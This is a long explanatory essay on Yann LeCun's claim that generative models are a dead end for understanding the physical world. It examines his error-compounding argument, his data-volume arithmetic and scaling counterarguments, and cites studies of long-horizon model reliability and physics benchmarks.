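# Are generative models a dead end for human-level understanding of the physical world?

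## What is claimed, and by whom

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns the statistical patterns in data well enough to produce new examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use generative models of text, and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora use generative models of video. Researchers disagree about whether such methods can ever give a machine a small child's working sense that an unsupported cup falls, that a ball behind a sofa still exists, and that a full bucket is harder to push than an empty one.

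Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computer science, and spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving to build an alternative. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence or AMI Labs, is based in Paris. Bloomberg reported that it raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion (*Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). The New York Times used the words "Dead End" in the headline of a January 2026 interview with him. NYU Courant (2026) summarised the interview as a warning that the industry's emphasis on language models could stall the development of real intelligence.

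The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's skepticism. He has argued for more than a decade that statistical prediction copies the patterns of language without any grasp of cause or logic, though his remedy, as the news site The Decoder notes, is to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Other researchers expect larger models, with more data and computing power, to keep closing the gap with human understanding.

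### How the models learn

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In training, engineers feed it existing text, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. To write, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. Such a model is called autoregressive because it produces a sequence one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input and answers in text.

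Most video generators use diffusion or a close variant called flow matching. In training, engineers add random noise to a real clip. The network receives the noisy clip, predicts a correction that would make it less noisy, and is scored by how far that correction is from the right one. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the network as learning a field of arrows that point back towards real data. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and follows the arrows over many steps. Many generators do this on a compressed code and decode the result into pixels at the end. LeCun's objection applies to them too, because the code has to keep enough detail to redraw the frame.

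LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It receives a clip with a part missing, which may be the future, and predicts a representation of that part, meaning the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input. Its score is the distance between the predicted list and the one computed from the real footage. An encoder network makes the representations and a predictor network forecasts them. The two learn together, with some safeguard to stop the encoder from giving every input the same representation. Because a JEPA doesn't generate the missing footage, its encoder can drop unpredictable details.

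"World model" is a looser term. LeCun uses it for a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action, which several designs could do. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese account of his September keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV, lists four rival approaches under the name: video generators such as Sora and Google DeepMind's Genie, World Labs' explorable 3D scenes, Nvidia's simulators, and JEPA.

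### LeCun's position in 2026

In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun said that language systems fool people into thinking they are smart, but "they are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also reports that he dismissed as "complete BS" the industry's bet that large language models (LLMs) will reach human-level intelligence. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he showed a slide in red capitals telling anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs, and he urged colleagues to "abandon" generative models altogether.

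LeCun criticized video generators in July at the RAISE Summit in Paris. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world." He argued that most of what happens in front of a camera is unpredictable, and that video generators invent plausible detail for what they can't predict.

In Seoul in October, LeCun based his argument on what machines still cannot do. He said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car has full "level five" autonomy, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. To LeCun, this means that language "turns out to be easy" and the real world does not, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

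In the same speech, LeCun conceded that predicting the next word works very well where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics. He granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, and that language models effectively capture the knowledge in text, images and video. But he said they lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he described current AI as replaying accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software.

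That exemption fits poorly with what he said at Brown, where he defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks and solve new problems without prior training, and denied that language models have it. By any ordinary reading, a theorem that nobody has proved before is a new problem. So the general claim that these models only repeat what they have absorbed looks weak, and the narrower claim about the physical world needs its own evidence.

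The absence of household robots is weaker evidence against generative models than it seems. It also counts against every other method anyone has tried, including JEPA, and a household robot can fail because it lacks good hands, cheap hardware or safety approval. LeCun acknowledges that his own approach is unfinished. AMI Labs' world models are at an early stage, and he told the Brown audience that nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning (breaking a long task into levels of smaller steps). His best case for the next five years is that researchers might be convinced they are on a good path.

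### The case for scaling

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued against LeCun's position in late 2025 in *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, a Pioneer Works discussion moderated by Janna Levin. Asked whether language models understand, Brown answered yes and LeCun answered "sort of", according to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*.

Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution. Natural selection follows a crude rule, leave more offspring, yet at sufficient scale it produced eyes and brains. "Predict the next token" is equally crude, and he thought it equally capable of producing complex machinery. As evidence, according to The Decoder, he said that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were absent from their training data, and that researchers who trace a network's activity as it works on a mathematics problem find computational pathways that nobody programmed.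 He saw no sign of saturation. LeCun thought that progress was already levelling off, according to Thoughtful Technologist's notes on the debate, *Do LLMs Understand?*

Brown answered the complaint that machines need far more data than children do by arguing that final ability matters and speed of learning is a side issue. Chess programs, Brown noted, play vastly more games than any grandmaster and still end up stronger. A cat learns to walk in a week and a human takes a year, but that does not make the cat more intelligent.

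LeCun replied that a model can assign a probability to every word in a finite dictionary, but nobody can list everything that might happen next in a room. He said researchers had tried for twenty years to apply the same method to video and had failed. According to the same notes, he also predicted that an LLM will never clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher.

Brown and LeCun partly talked past each other. Brown's examples came from mathematics, where LeCun makes concessions. They support the general premise that training a network on a simple prediction target can lead it to develop methods nobody wrote down, and anyone who thinks token prediction is inherently shallow has to account for them. They don't settle whether the same thing happens for physical events such as a cup falling. The evolutionary analogy helps less here, because evolution worked on bodies that had to survive in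 the physical world, so gravity was part of the feedback from the start. A model trained on text learns about physics from what people have written.

### Three claims that travel together

LeCun's case contains three claims, and a reader can accept any of them without the others.

One argument is that errors build up when a model generates token by token. If each token has some chance *e* of being a mistake, and mistakes are independent and can't be corrected, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1−*e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. LeCun has used this argument in lectures since 2023. In *Learning Abstractions* he makes a related complaint, that a pure language model does not search among possible answers for the best one. The worry about accumulating error also applies to a JEPA that plans several steps ahead, since it too has to build each prediction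 on the last.

Another is that text carries too little about the world. LeCun supports it with a piece of arithmetic. The public text of the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, at two or three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes. A child's two optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second between them, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

2 × 10^6 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

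(Published versions vary. The Decoder gives 20 megabytes a second, which would make the total ten times larger, and 雷峰网 gives 60,000 waking hours, which is more hours than there are in four years.) The totals for the child and the language model match, so the calculation does not show that language models are short of data by volume. The argument depends on what the bytes are about and how much of a child's visual stream is repetition.

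The remaining claim is that predicting pixels is the wrong training goal. In an example from 雷峰网's account, a camera points at the corner of a room, and the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, which can't be known from the current frame. LeCun's preferred example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature and ignores the position of each molecule. He argues that a system that has to account for every pixel spends its effort on the kind of detail this law leaves out.

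The claims strike different machines:

| Model | Output token by token? | Learns mostly from text? | Must reproduce visual detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vision-language model | Yes | Text plus images or video | Usually no |
| Diffusion video generator | Usually no | No, from video with captions | Yes, directly or through a compressed code |
| JEPA | No | No | No |

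Evidence that long chains of tokens stay accurate would weaken the case against language models but would not affect the case against video generators. Likewise, a video generator's mistakes about collisions are not evidence about what text contains.

### How dead is a dead end?

In its strongest sense, "dead end" means that no generative model, whatever its size or training data, could understand physical dynamics as well as humans do. LeCun's line at RAISE reads that way, as does his remark at the VivaTech fair, quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models. One clear success would refute this claim, but proving it would take an argument from principle, because however many models fail, a later one might succeed.

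A milder reading is that generative models could reach human-level understanding, but would need so much data and computing that another route makes more sense. According to 雷峰网, LeCun contrasts a teenager's roughly twenty hours of driving practice with billions of hours of recorded driving. This comparison is about efficiency, so it supports only the milder reading. Brown uses the chess example to accept much of this point but deny that it matters. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare designs using equal data and computing power.

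Alternatively, a generative model may be useful but insufficient without an added component, such as a planner or a separate world model. AMI Labs itself has proposed such a combination. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that its researcher Quentin Garrido, speaking in Seoul in October, suggested joining a world model, which predicts the results of actions, to a fast vision-language-action model, which chooses a robot's movements. Action models of that type are commonly built from vision-language models, so the robot would still use a generative model.

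LeCun describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best as "no longer pure LLMs". That is a fair description, but this last reading becomes impossible to refute if every successful addition moves a system out of the category. The useful test is to run the same model with and without the extra component and measure the difference.

### What would count as understanding

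"Understanding physical dynamics" can mean at least four things that a laboratory can measure. The least demanding is recognising impossible events. Researchers show a model two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible (for example, a ball vanishes behind a screen), and check whether the impossible one produces the larger prediction error. Psychologists test infants on the same principle by measuring how long they look. LeCun said at RAISE that V-JEPA, the video version of his design, can already flag such events.

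Predicting outcomes is more demanding. For example, a model might see the first second of a throw and have to predict where the ball will be after the third. Extrapolating laws is harder still, because the test cases fall outside the range of the training data. A model that learned from slow, light balls has to handle fast, heavy ones, and memorised examples no longer help. In his dishwasher example, LeCun uses "understanding" to mean acting successfully, which is measured by how often the robot finishes the job.

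A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. LeCun points out in *Learning Abstractions* that astronomers were good at predicting the paths of planets long before anyone put the Sun at the centre. By his timeline of infancy, babies learn in their first few months, when they can hardly grip anything, that hidden objects persist. A video model might register a ball's disappearance and still misjudge where a visible one will land. Results on impossible events therefore cannot substitute for results with robots, or vice versa.

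Judging whether a model's understanding is "human-level" also requires giving people the same test. A model that scores 70% is close to human level if adults score 72% on the same clips, but far below it if they score 98%. Adults do misjudge how objects will move, so a near-perfect human score can't be assumed. Researchers also have to specify which humans they mean. LeCun's comparisons range from a house cat to a four-year-old, a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old learner driver, and a model could match one of them while falling far short of the next.

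## Do errors build up when a model writes token by token?

LeCun's argument about accumulating error rests on multiplication. Suppose that each token has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. Then the first token is good with probability 1−*e*, the first two with probability (1−*e*)^2, and all *n* with probability

P(correct) = (1−*e*)^*n*.

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a 10,000-token answer (the length of a long magazine article) contains no errors is 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005, or about one in 22,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when the error rate is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. According to the trade publication PPC Land, LeCun wrote in his slides for a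 September 2025 seminar at New York University, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

The same formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for task length. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* can complete ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps before its chance of making no errors drops below half. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%, so an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can finish. Even if the formula held exactly, it would limit only how far a given model can go. The claim that such models are "doomed" also assumes that the error rate *e* can't fall far enough.

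In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun called independence, which the formula assumes, "a very strong assumption". He also gave a version of the argument that relies less on compounding. Developers can train a model on the 80% or so of questions that people commonly ask, he said, but the remaining questions are too varied to cover, and the model will answer them with nonsense. He is claiming that *e* is large for unfamiliar questions, which could be true even if errors never accumulated.

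### Errors that come in clusters

The formula spreads errors evenly, but real errors can cluster. A model might write nine in ten answers without error, but misread the question in the tenth and get 1% of that answer's tokens wrong. Its average error rate would still be one in a thousand tokens, yet 90% of its 10,000-token answers would contain no errors.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges the formula in another way. It separates a small number of key tokens, where errors concentrate, from the many others that grammar and context nearly determine. This distinction alone doesn't make a flawless answer more likely. If 500 tokens out of 10,000 are key and the model gets 2% of them wrong, the average is still one error in a thousand tokens, and the chance of a flawless answer is still about 0.00004. Long answers are more reliable than the formula predicts only if the number of key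 tokens grows more slowly than the text. That is plausible for repetitive code, but less so for a proof that introduces a new idea on every page.

Dependence between errors can also raise the error rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a case in which each error makes later ones more likely. If *q* is the error rate on text with no earlier errors and *c* measures the effect of earlier errors, the rate at step *t* is roughly *q*(1+*c*)^(*t*−1). If both are 0.001, the error rate nearly triples by step 1,000 and reaches 15% by step 5,000. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

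This kind of snowballing doesn't change the probability that a text has no errors, because that probability depends only on how the model behaves while everything it has written so far is correct. Snowballing matters after the first error, when the model may or may not recover.

### Errors that the model repairs

LeCun's formula assumes that a model never gets back. Miranda sets beside it a model with two states, on track and off track, and a fixed chance *r* of returning at each step. Let *x* be the probability of being off track. At each step a fraction *r* of the off-track cases return and a fraction *e* of the on-track cases slip, so

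next *x* = (1−*r*)*x* + *e*(1−*x*).

The probability stops changing when *x* = *e*/(*e*+*r*), which is about 2% for *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.05. It reaches that level within about a hundred tokens and stays there however long the text is.

Suppose a model makes an error about once every 1,000 tokens and takes about twenty tokens to recover each time. It will almost never write 10,000 tokens without an error, but it will finish on track about 98 times in 100. If *e* is the chance of an error at each token and *n* is the number of tokens, (1−*e*)^*n* is the probability of making no errors at all, which is much lower than the probability of ending correct.

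Some errors are permanent, though. If one error in a hundred is beyond repair, the chance of avoiding all of those is (1−0.01*e*)^*n*, and exponential decay comes back at a hundredth of the speed. With the same values of *e* and *r*:

| Length in tokens | Never erred | Ends on track, if every error is repairable | Avoids permanent errors, if 1 error in 100 is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
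| 1,000 | 37% | 98% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 98% | 90% |

The share of errors that are permanent depends on the task. A wrong guess in the intermediate steps does no harm if the final answer is right. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, has less room for error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. Most of the other actions could have gone wrong without doing harm, but a message sent to the wrong person is hard to take back.

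Language models sometimes correct themselves mid-text. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a small Llama model the false opening that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. The model continued "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. In other runs, it continued with a wrong company. This one anecdote is enough to show that *r* isn't zero, but finding out how large it is requires measurement.

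Formal results that predict decay depend on ruling out such corrections. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives a probability of failure that approaches 1 exponentially as the text gets longer, because a wrong beginning distorts everything after it. A closely related paper, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), explicitly assumes that adding tokens to two texts that have diverged never brings them closer together. But a model can bring them closer by writing "Wait, no" and correcting itself. Majumdar accepts that a harmless paraphrase isn't an error and that occasional checks by a reliable verifier slow the decay.

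### What imitation teaches and leaves out

A well-studied cause of a low *r* is that the training data contains few examples of recovering from mistakes. Training a language model on human text is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. Experts rarely make serious mistakes, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed how errors build up when a learner imitates an expert. The learner errs with probability ε in situations the expert would have reached. One error can put it in a situation the expert never met, where it may keep failing for all the remaining steps. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps therefore grows as ε*T*^2, compared with ε*T* for a learner that recovers at once. With ε = 0.001 and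 *T* = 100, that means up to 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter called Razied, who gives an example from chess. A model writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. It then treats the capture as fact, which takes it further from anything in a chess book, and its moves stop making sense. The standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, collects an expert's advice on what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds that advice to the training data. Razied doubted that anyone could do this for language, because the corrections would have to be many times larger than the internet.

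Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on situations that its own mistakes created, without needing a human to write out the corrections. The model writes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues.

Another version of the argument, also found in the discussion of Razied's comment, does not require any token to be wrong. If a model's habits differ slightly from those of human writers at every token, then the chance that a human would have written one of its texts, compared with a typical human text, shrinks exponentially with length. This is correct, but it measures how closely the model's writing resembles human writing, not whether it is wrong. The chance that one novelist would have written another's text shrinks in the same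 way if their habits differ, even if neither writes nonsense.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra weakened the pessimistic result even for pure imitation in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They analysed log loss, the quantity that language-model training reduces. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the expert's choices, added up over the whole demonstration, so reducing it makes entire sequences resemble the expert's. Foster and colleagues proved that a learner doesn't need more demonstrations as the task gets longer, provided that the total reward at stake stays fixed, the learner can represent the expert, and the set of strategies it chooses among doesn't grow more complex with length. In LeCun's terms, *e* can then shrink as *n* grows. If *e* is 0.1/*n*, for example, (1−*e*)^*n* stays near 0.9 at any length. The condition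 that the learner can represent the expert is hard to meet when the expert is a human writer whose reasons aren't in the text.

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan found a different fault in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They gave models a map of several paths leading out from one centre and asked for the path to a named endpoint. During training the model always sees the correct path so far, so from the second point onwards it can follow the only connection available. Only the choice of the first point requires looking ahead. The models never learned to make that choice and picked a path at random. This failure is a single large error at the start, not a build-up of errors, and training did not correct it because the models could predict every later token without looking ahead. Predicting several future tokens at once, without seeing the correct ones, helped in some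 of their tests.

### How long models stay on course

Sinha and colleagues built a simple task to isolate a model's ability to keep repeating the same steps over many turns. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model gets a word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

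When the models answered directly, without writing out their working, nearly all of them were close to perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so it fell faster than LeCun's formula predicts from a nearly perfect first turn.

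To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors they added, the worse the models did at turn 100. Long inputs alone no longer caused much trouble for models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean. But even these models got worse when the record contained errors.

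Thinking stopped errors from building up. A thinking model writes out its working before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to make that working useful. Qwen3 models in thinking mode held their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success over plausible continuation, or because the models don't refer back to their earlier answers. The second explanation would mean that these models avoid old errors without fixing them.

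This result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula, (1−*e*)^*n*, because extra working takes extra tokens and the formula treats each one as another chance to fail. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, could not chain even a handful of additions in one turn, while its thinking counterpart R1 managed over 100. LeCun had complained to Fridman that a language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. Thinking models get around this limit by writing more tokens on harder problems.

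Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The test scores only the final total, so errors that the model corrects along the way don't count. GPT-5's result is equivalent to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Addition is somewhat easier for the models than many real tasks, because a network can add numbers in any order, while many real tasks have steps that depend on earlier ones.

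Agents that work over many turns recover less reliably. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tests of tool use. Between 79% and 96% of the runs contained an error, depending on the test, and the agent later repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. In the two-state model every error is eventually repaired, but this agent left most of its errors unrepaired, so LeCun's assumption of no recovery is close to the truth for it.

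Whether an agent recovers from an error depends largely on whether it gets a signal that something has gone wrong. In the simulated survival world of *ASIWorld* (2026), every agent configuration whose food ran out eventually saved itself by foraging, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. But when no error message prompted them, the same agents lost track of details and skipped the last stages of long jobs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, likewise finds that models correcting their reasoning without an outside signal don't reliably improve it, and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are bad at finding. If that is right, *r* may fall along with *e*, and better models won't gain as much as the simple calculation suggests.

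Engineering can compensate for some of this. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a long task into isolated steps stabilises performance, and that shortening what the model has to read does not by itself explain the gain. For systems in which a checker accepts or rejects each step, Miranda proposes plotting success against length to see whether the formula with recovery fits better than (1−*e*)^*n*, but provides no measurements. Any such test will have to account for the fact that failures also make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, which partly explains why long runs look unreliable.

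### A long proof without an error

A machine-checked proof has to be correct throughout. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*), for some constant *c* above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The model found an algorithm whose exponent grows only like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually drops below any fixed multiple of *n*. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

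OpenAI released the result with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from what came before. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind, so a person has to read the statement. Szeider did so in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result.

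Language models have produced Lean proofs of research results that run to many thousands of tokens. A single invalid step makes a Lean proof fail, so these long outputs are correct. But the published proofs came from search and checking, which greatly raise the odds of a correct result, so they aren't evidence that a model can write such a proof in a single pass.

If a checker looks only at finished 10,000-token texts, the model with *e* = 0.001 and no ability to repair errors needs about 22,000 attempts on average, or 220 million tokens, to produce a correct one. If the checker instead examines each 100-token piece before the model goes on, each piece has a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of being right. The model then writes each piece 1.1 times on average and finishes after about 11,000 tokens. With these checks, the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the text's length instead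 of exponentially. The method is still impractical when the error rate is high. At *e* = 0.1, each piece would take about 38,000 attempts.

Real searches are less tidy. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found the proof and Lean confirmed it. The Next Web reported that the search took 88 hours, and its article *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported another 17 for the Lean version. For a result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. About 60 copies of the model then ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments, and the whole effort took 31 million tokens. Failures are also hard to see from published solutions. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open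 problems in early October, but Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the system had solved under 10% of the problems it received.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with the proof checker Lean, told Fortune (2026) in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding material. The article suggested that Lean might remove this obstacle, since it does not accept a step just because it sounds plausible.

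LeCun can fairly reply that a model with a checker and a search procedure is the "major redesign" his slide allowed for. But an autoregressive model still writes every line in that system, so little remains of the case for abandoning such models.

### Video has no proof checker

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no program can check a generated video with the same certainty, so a frame in which a cup sinks into a table can't be reliably rejected and regenerated. Most diffusion generators produce the frames of a short clip together, so the error formula (1−*e*)^*n* doesn't directly apply to them. But a system that extends a clip one segment at a time builds each prediction on the last, as a JEPA does when it plans ahead, and long generated videos can drift.

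In predictions of physical events, error is usually measured as a distance. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error in a ball's predicted position by a factor *L* and adds a new error of 1 millimetre. If *L* is 0.95, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 20 millimetres. If *L* is 1.05, the total passes 2.6 metres after a hundred steps. *L* depends partly on the events being predicted. A marble rolling in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so small errors disappear. Collisions between billiard balls magnify small errors for any method of prediction, human or artificial.

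Errors are also harder to repair in video than in text. Written text is full of people correcting themselves, which a language model can imitate, but ordinary footage has no equivalent. If a generated ball rolls behind a sofa and wrongly disappears, the following frames look like a normal room without a ball, and no real recording shows a ball coming back to correct such a mistake. For these errors, *r* may be close to zero. A robot's camera partly protects it, because the robot can start its next prediction from what actually happened, whereas a model that predicts a whole minute ahead can use only its own earlier frames.

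## Can language models learn physics from text and images?

LeCun's comparison between the data a child takes in by sight and the text used to train a language model has changed since 2024. In March 2024, he put a model's training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each and the capacity of the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. On those figures, a four-year-old had taken in 58 times as much data by sight as the model's training text contained. By July 2026, he told an audience in Paris that the two amounts were about the same, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports. Training sets had grown, and he had lowered his figure for the optic nerve. The lower figure is consistent with an estimate cited in the *Highlights* post of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes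 a second for both eyes.

| Version of the sum | Training text | Optic nerve, per second | Child's visual input | Child's input ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 20 MB | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 58 |
| With 2 MB a second | 10^14 bytes | 2 MB | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | 1.2 |
| With 1 MB a second | 10^14 bytes | 1 MB | 5.8 × 10^13 bytes | 0.6 |

LeCun draws the same conclusion whether the ratio is 58 or 0.6, so his conclusion can't depend on the ratio. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him inferring from the 1-megabyte version that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

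### What the bytes contain

At 2 megabytes a second, an hour spent staring at a ceiling comes to 7.2 billion bytes, about as much as 12,000 novels. Almost all of it repeats what came a moment before. The *Highlights* post includes a similar guess about the whole four years, that the real information content is orders of magnitude lower than the raw count.

LeCun accepts that visual data is redundant, but says a system can still learn a lot from it about how the world works. He has a point, because a system that learns by predicting needs some redundancy. A stream of random digits has none, so there is nothing in it to learn. Neither the raw byte count nor the compressed one therefore measures how much physics a system can learn from the data.

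Text records what people have already noticed by watching the world. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall" takes up 24 bytes. LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that infants learn this at about ten months, after throwing many toys off their highchairs. A textbook also explains how fast objects fall, which infants don't work out for themselves.

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already. LeCun told Fridman that language represents perception only approximately, and that people understand one another because they share an experience of the physical world that language models lack. That gap surely exists, but the byte count doesn't measure how large it is.

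People born blind know that cups fall, that full buckets are heavy and that a ball behind a sofa still exists, and they learned this without any of the 10^14 bytes of visual data that LeCun counts. LeCun can answer that they have other senses. In the Fridman interview, he said that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision, and hearing a little less. Blind people therefore show that a person can learn physics without visual data, but not that text alone is enough, because they also handle objects and hear them land.

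Extra footage doesn't guarantee understanding either. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 version of LeCun's own video design, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Yet in *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) report that it scored 57.5% on a test of recognizing physically impossible events, where guessing would score 50% and people score 96%.

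Current chatbots also train on images, and many on video. LeCun told Manyika that many people had tried to "tokenize the world" by cutting video into small squares, treating each square like a word and training a huge model to predict the next frames. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," he said, for the same reason that he rejects predicting pixels. But most vision-language models only have to produce words, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

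### The object on the table

In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun gave an example of something he thought a model trained only on text would never learn, however powerful it became. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, anyone can tell that the object will move too. LeCun said he believed no text explains this.

He was wrong about the example. By 2023, chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer the question correctly and explain when the object would slide instead. In standard mechanics, friction can exert a force of at most *μmg* on an object of mass *m*, where *μ* measures how well the two surfaces grip and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass cancels, so the object stays put on the table as long as the table's acceleration is below *μg*. With *μ* = 0.4, that is about 3.9 metres per second squared. Textbooks set the same problem with a crate on the back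 of an accelerating lorry, and a model that has learned to solve that version can use the same reasoning for the table.

This is only one question, though, and people discussed it so widely that the answer may have been in later models' training data. By March 2024 LeCun had shifted his claim to harder cases, telling Fridman there were "probably more complex scenarios" that a language model might never have encountered and could not judge.

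Written examples like this are also limited because they can only test physics that people can express in words. If people know something about a swaying bucket that they can't put into a sentence, we can't find out from a written exam whether a chatbot knows it too. Tests with pictures and video come closer to measuring such knowledge.

### Elementary questions about pictures

A vision-language model that gets a physics question wrong may have misread the scene, lacked the relevant physics, or failed to apply the physics it knows to what it saw. A total score doesn't distinguish these faults, so the useful studies examine the wrong answers.

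*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 58% of the questions include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly. They gave one question from each family to four people, who worked with pen and paper, and kept the family only if at least three of them solved it.

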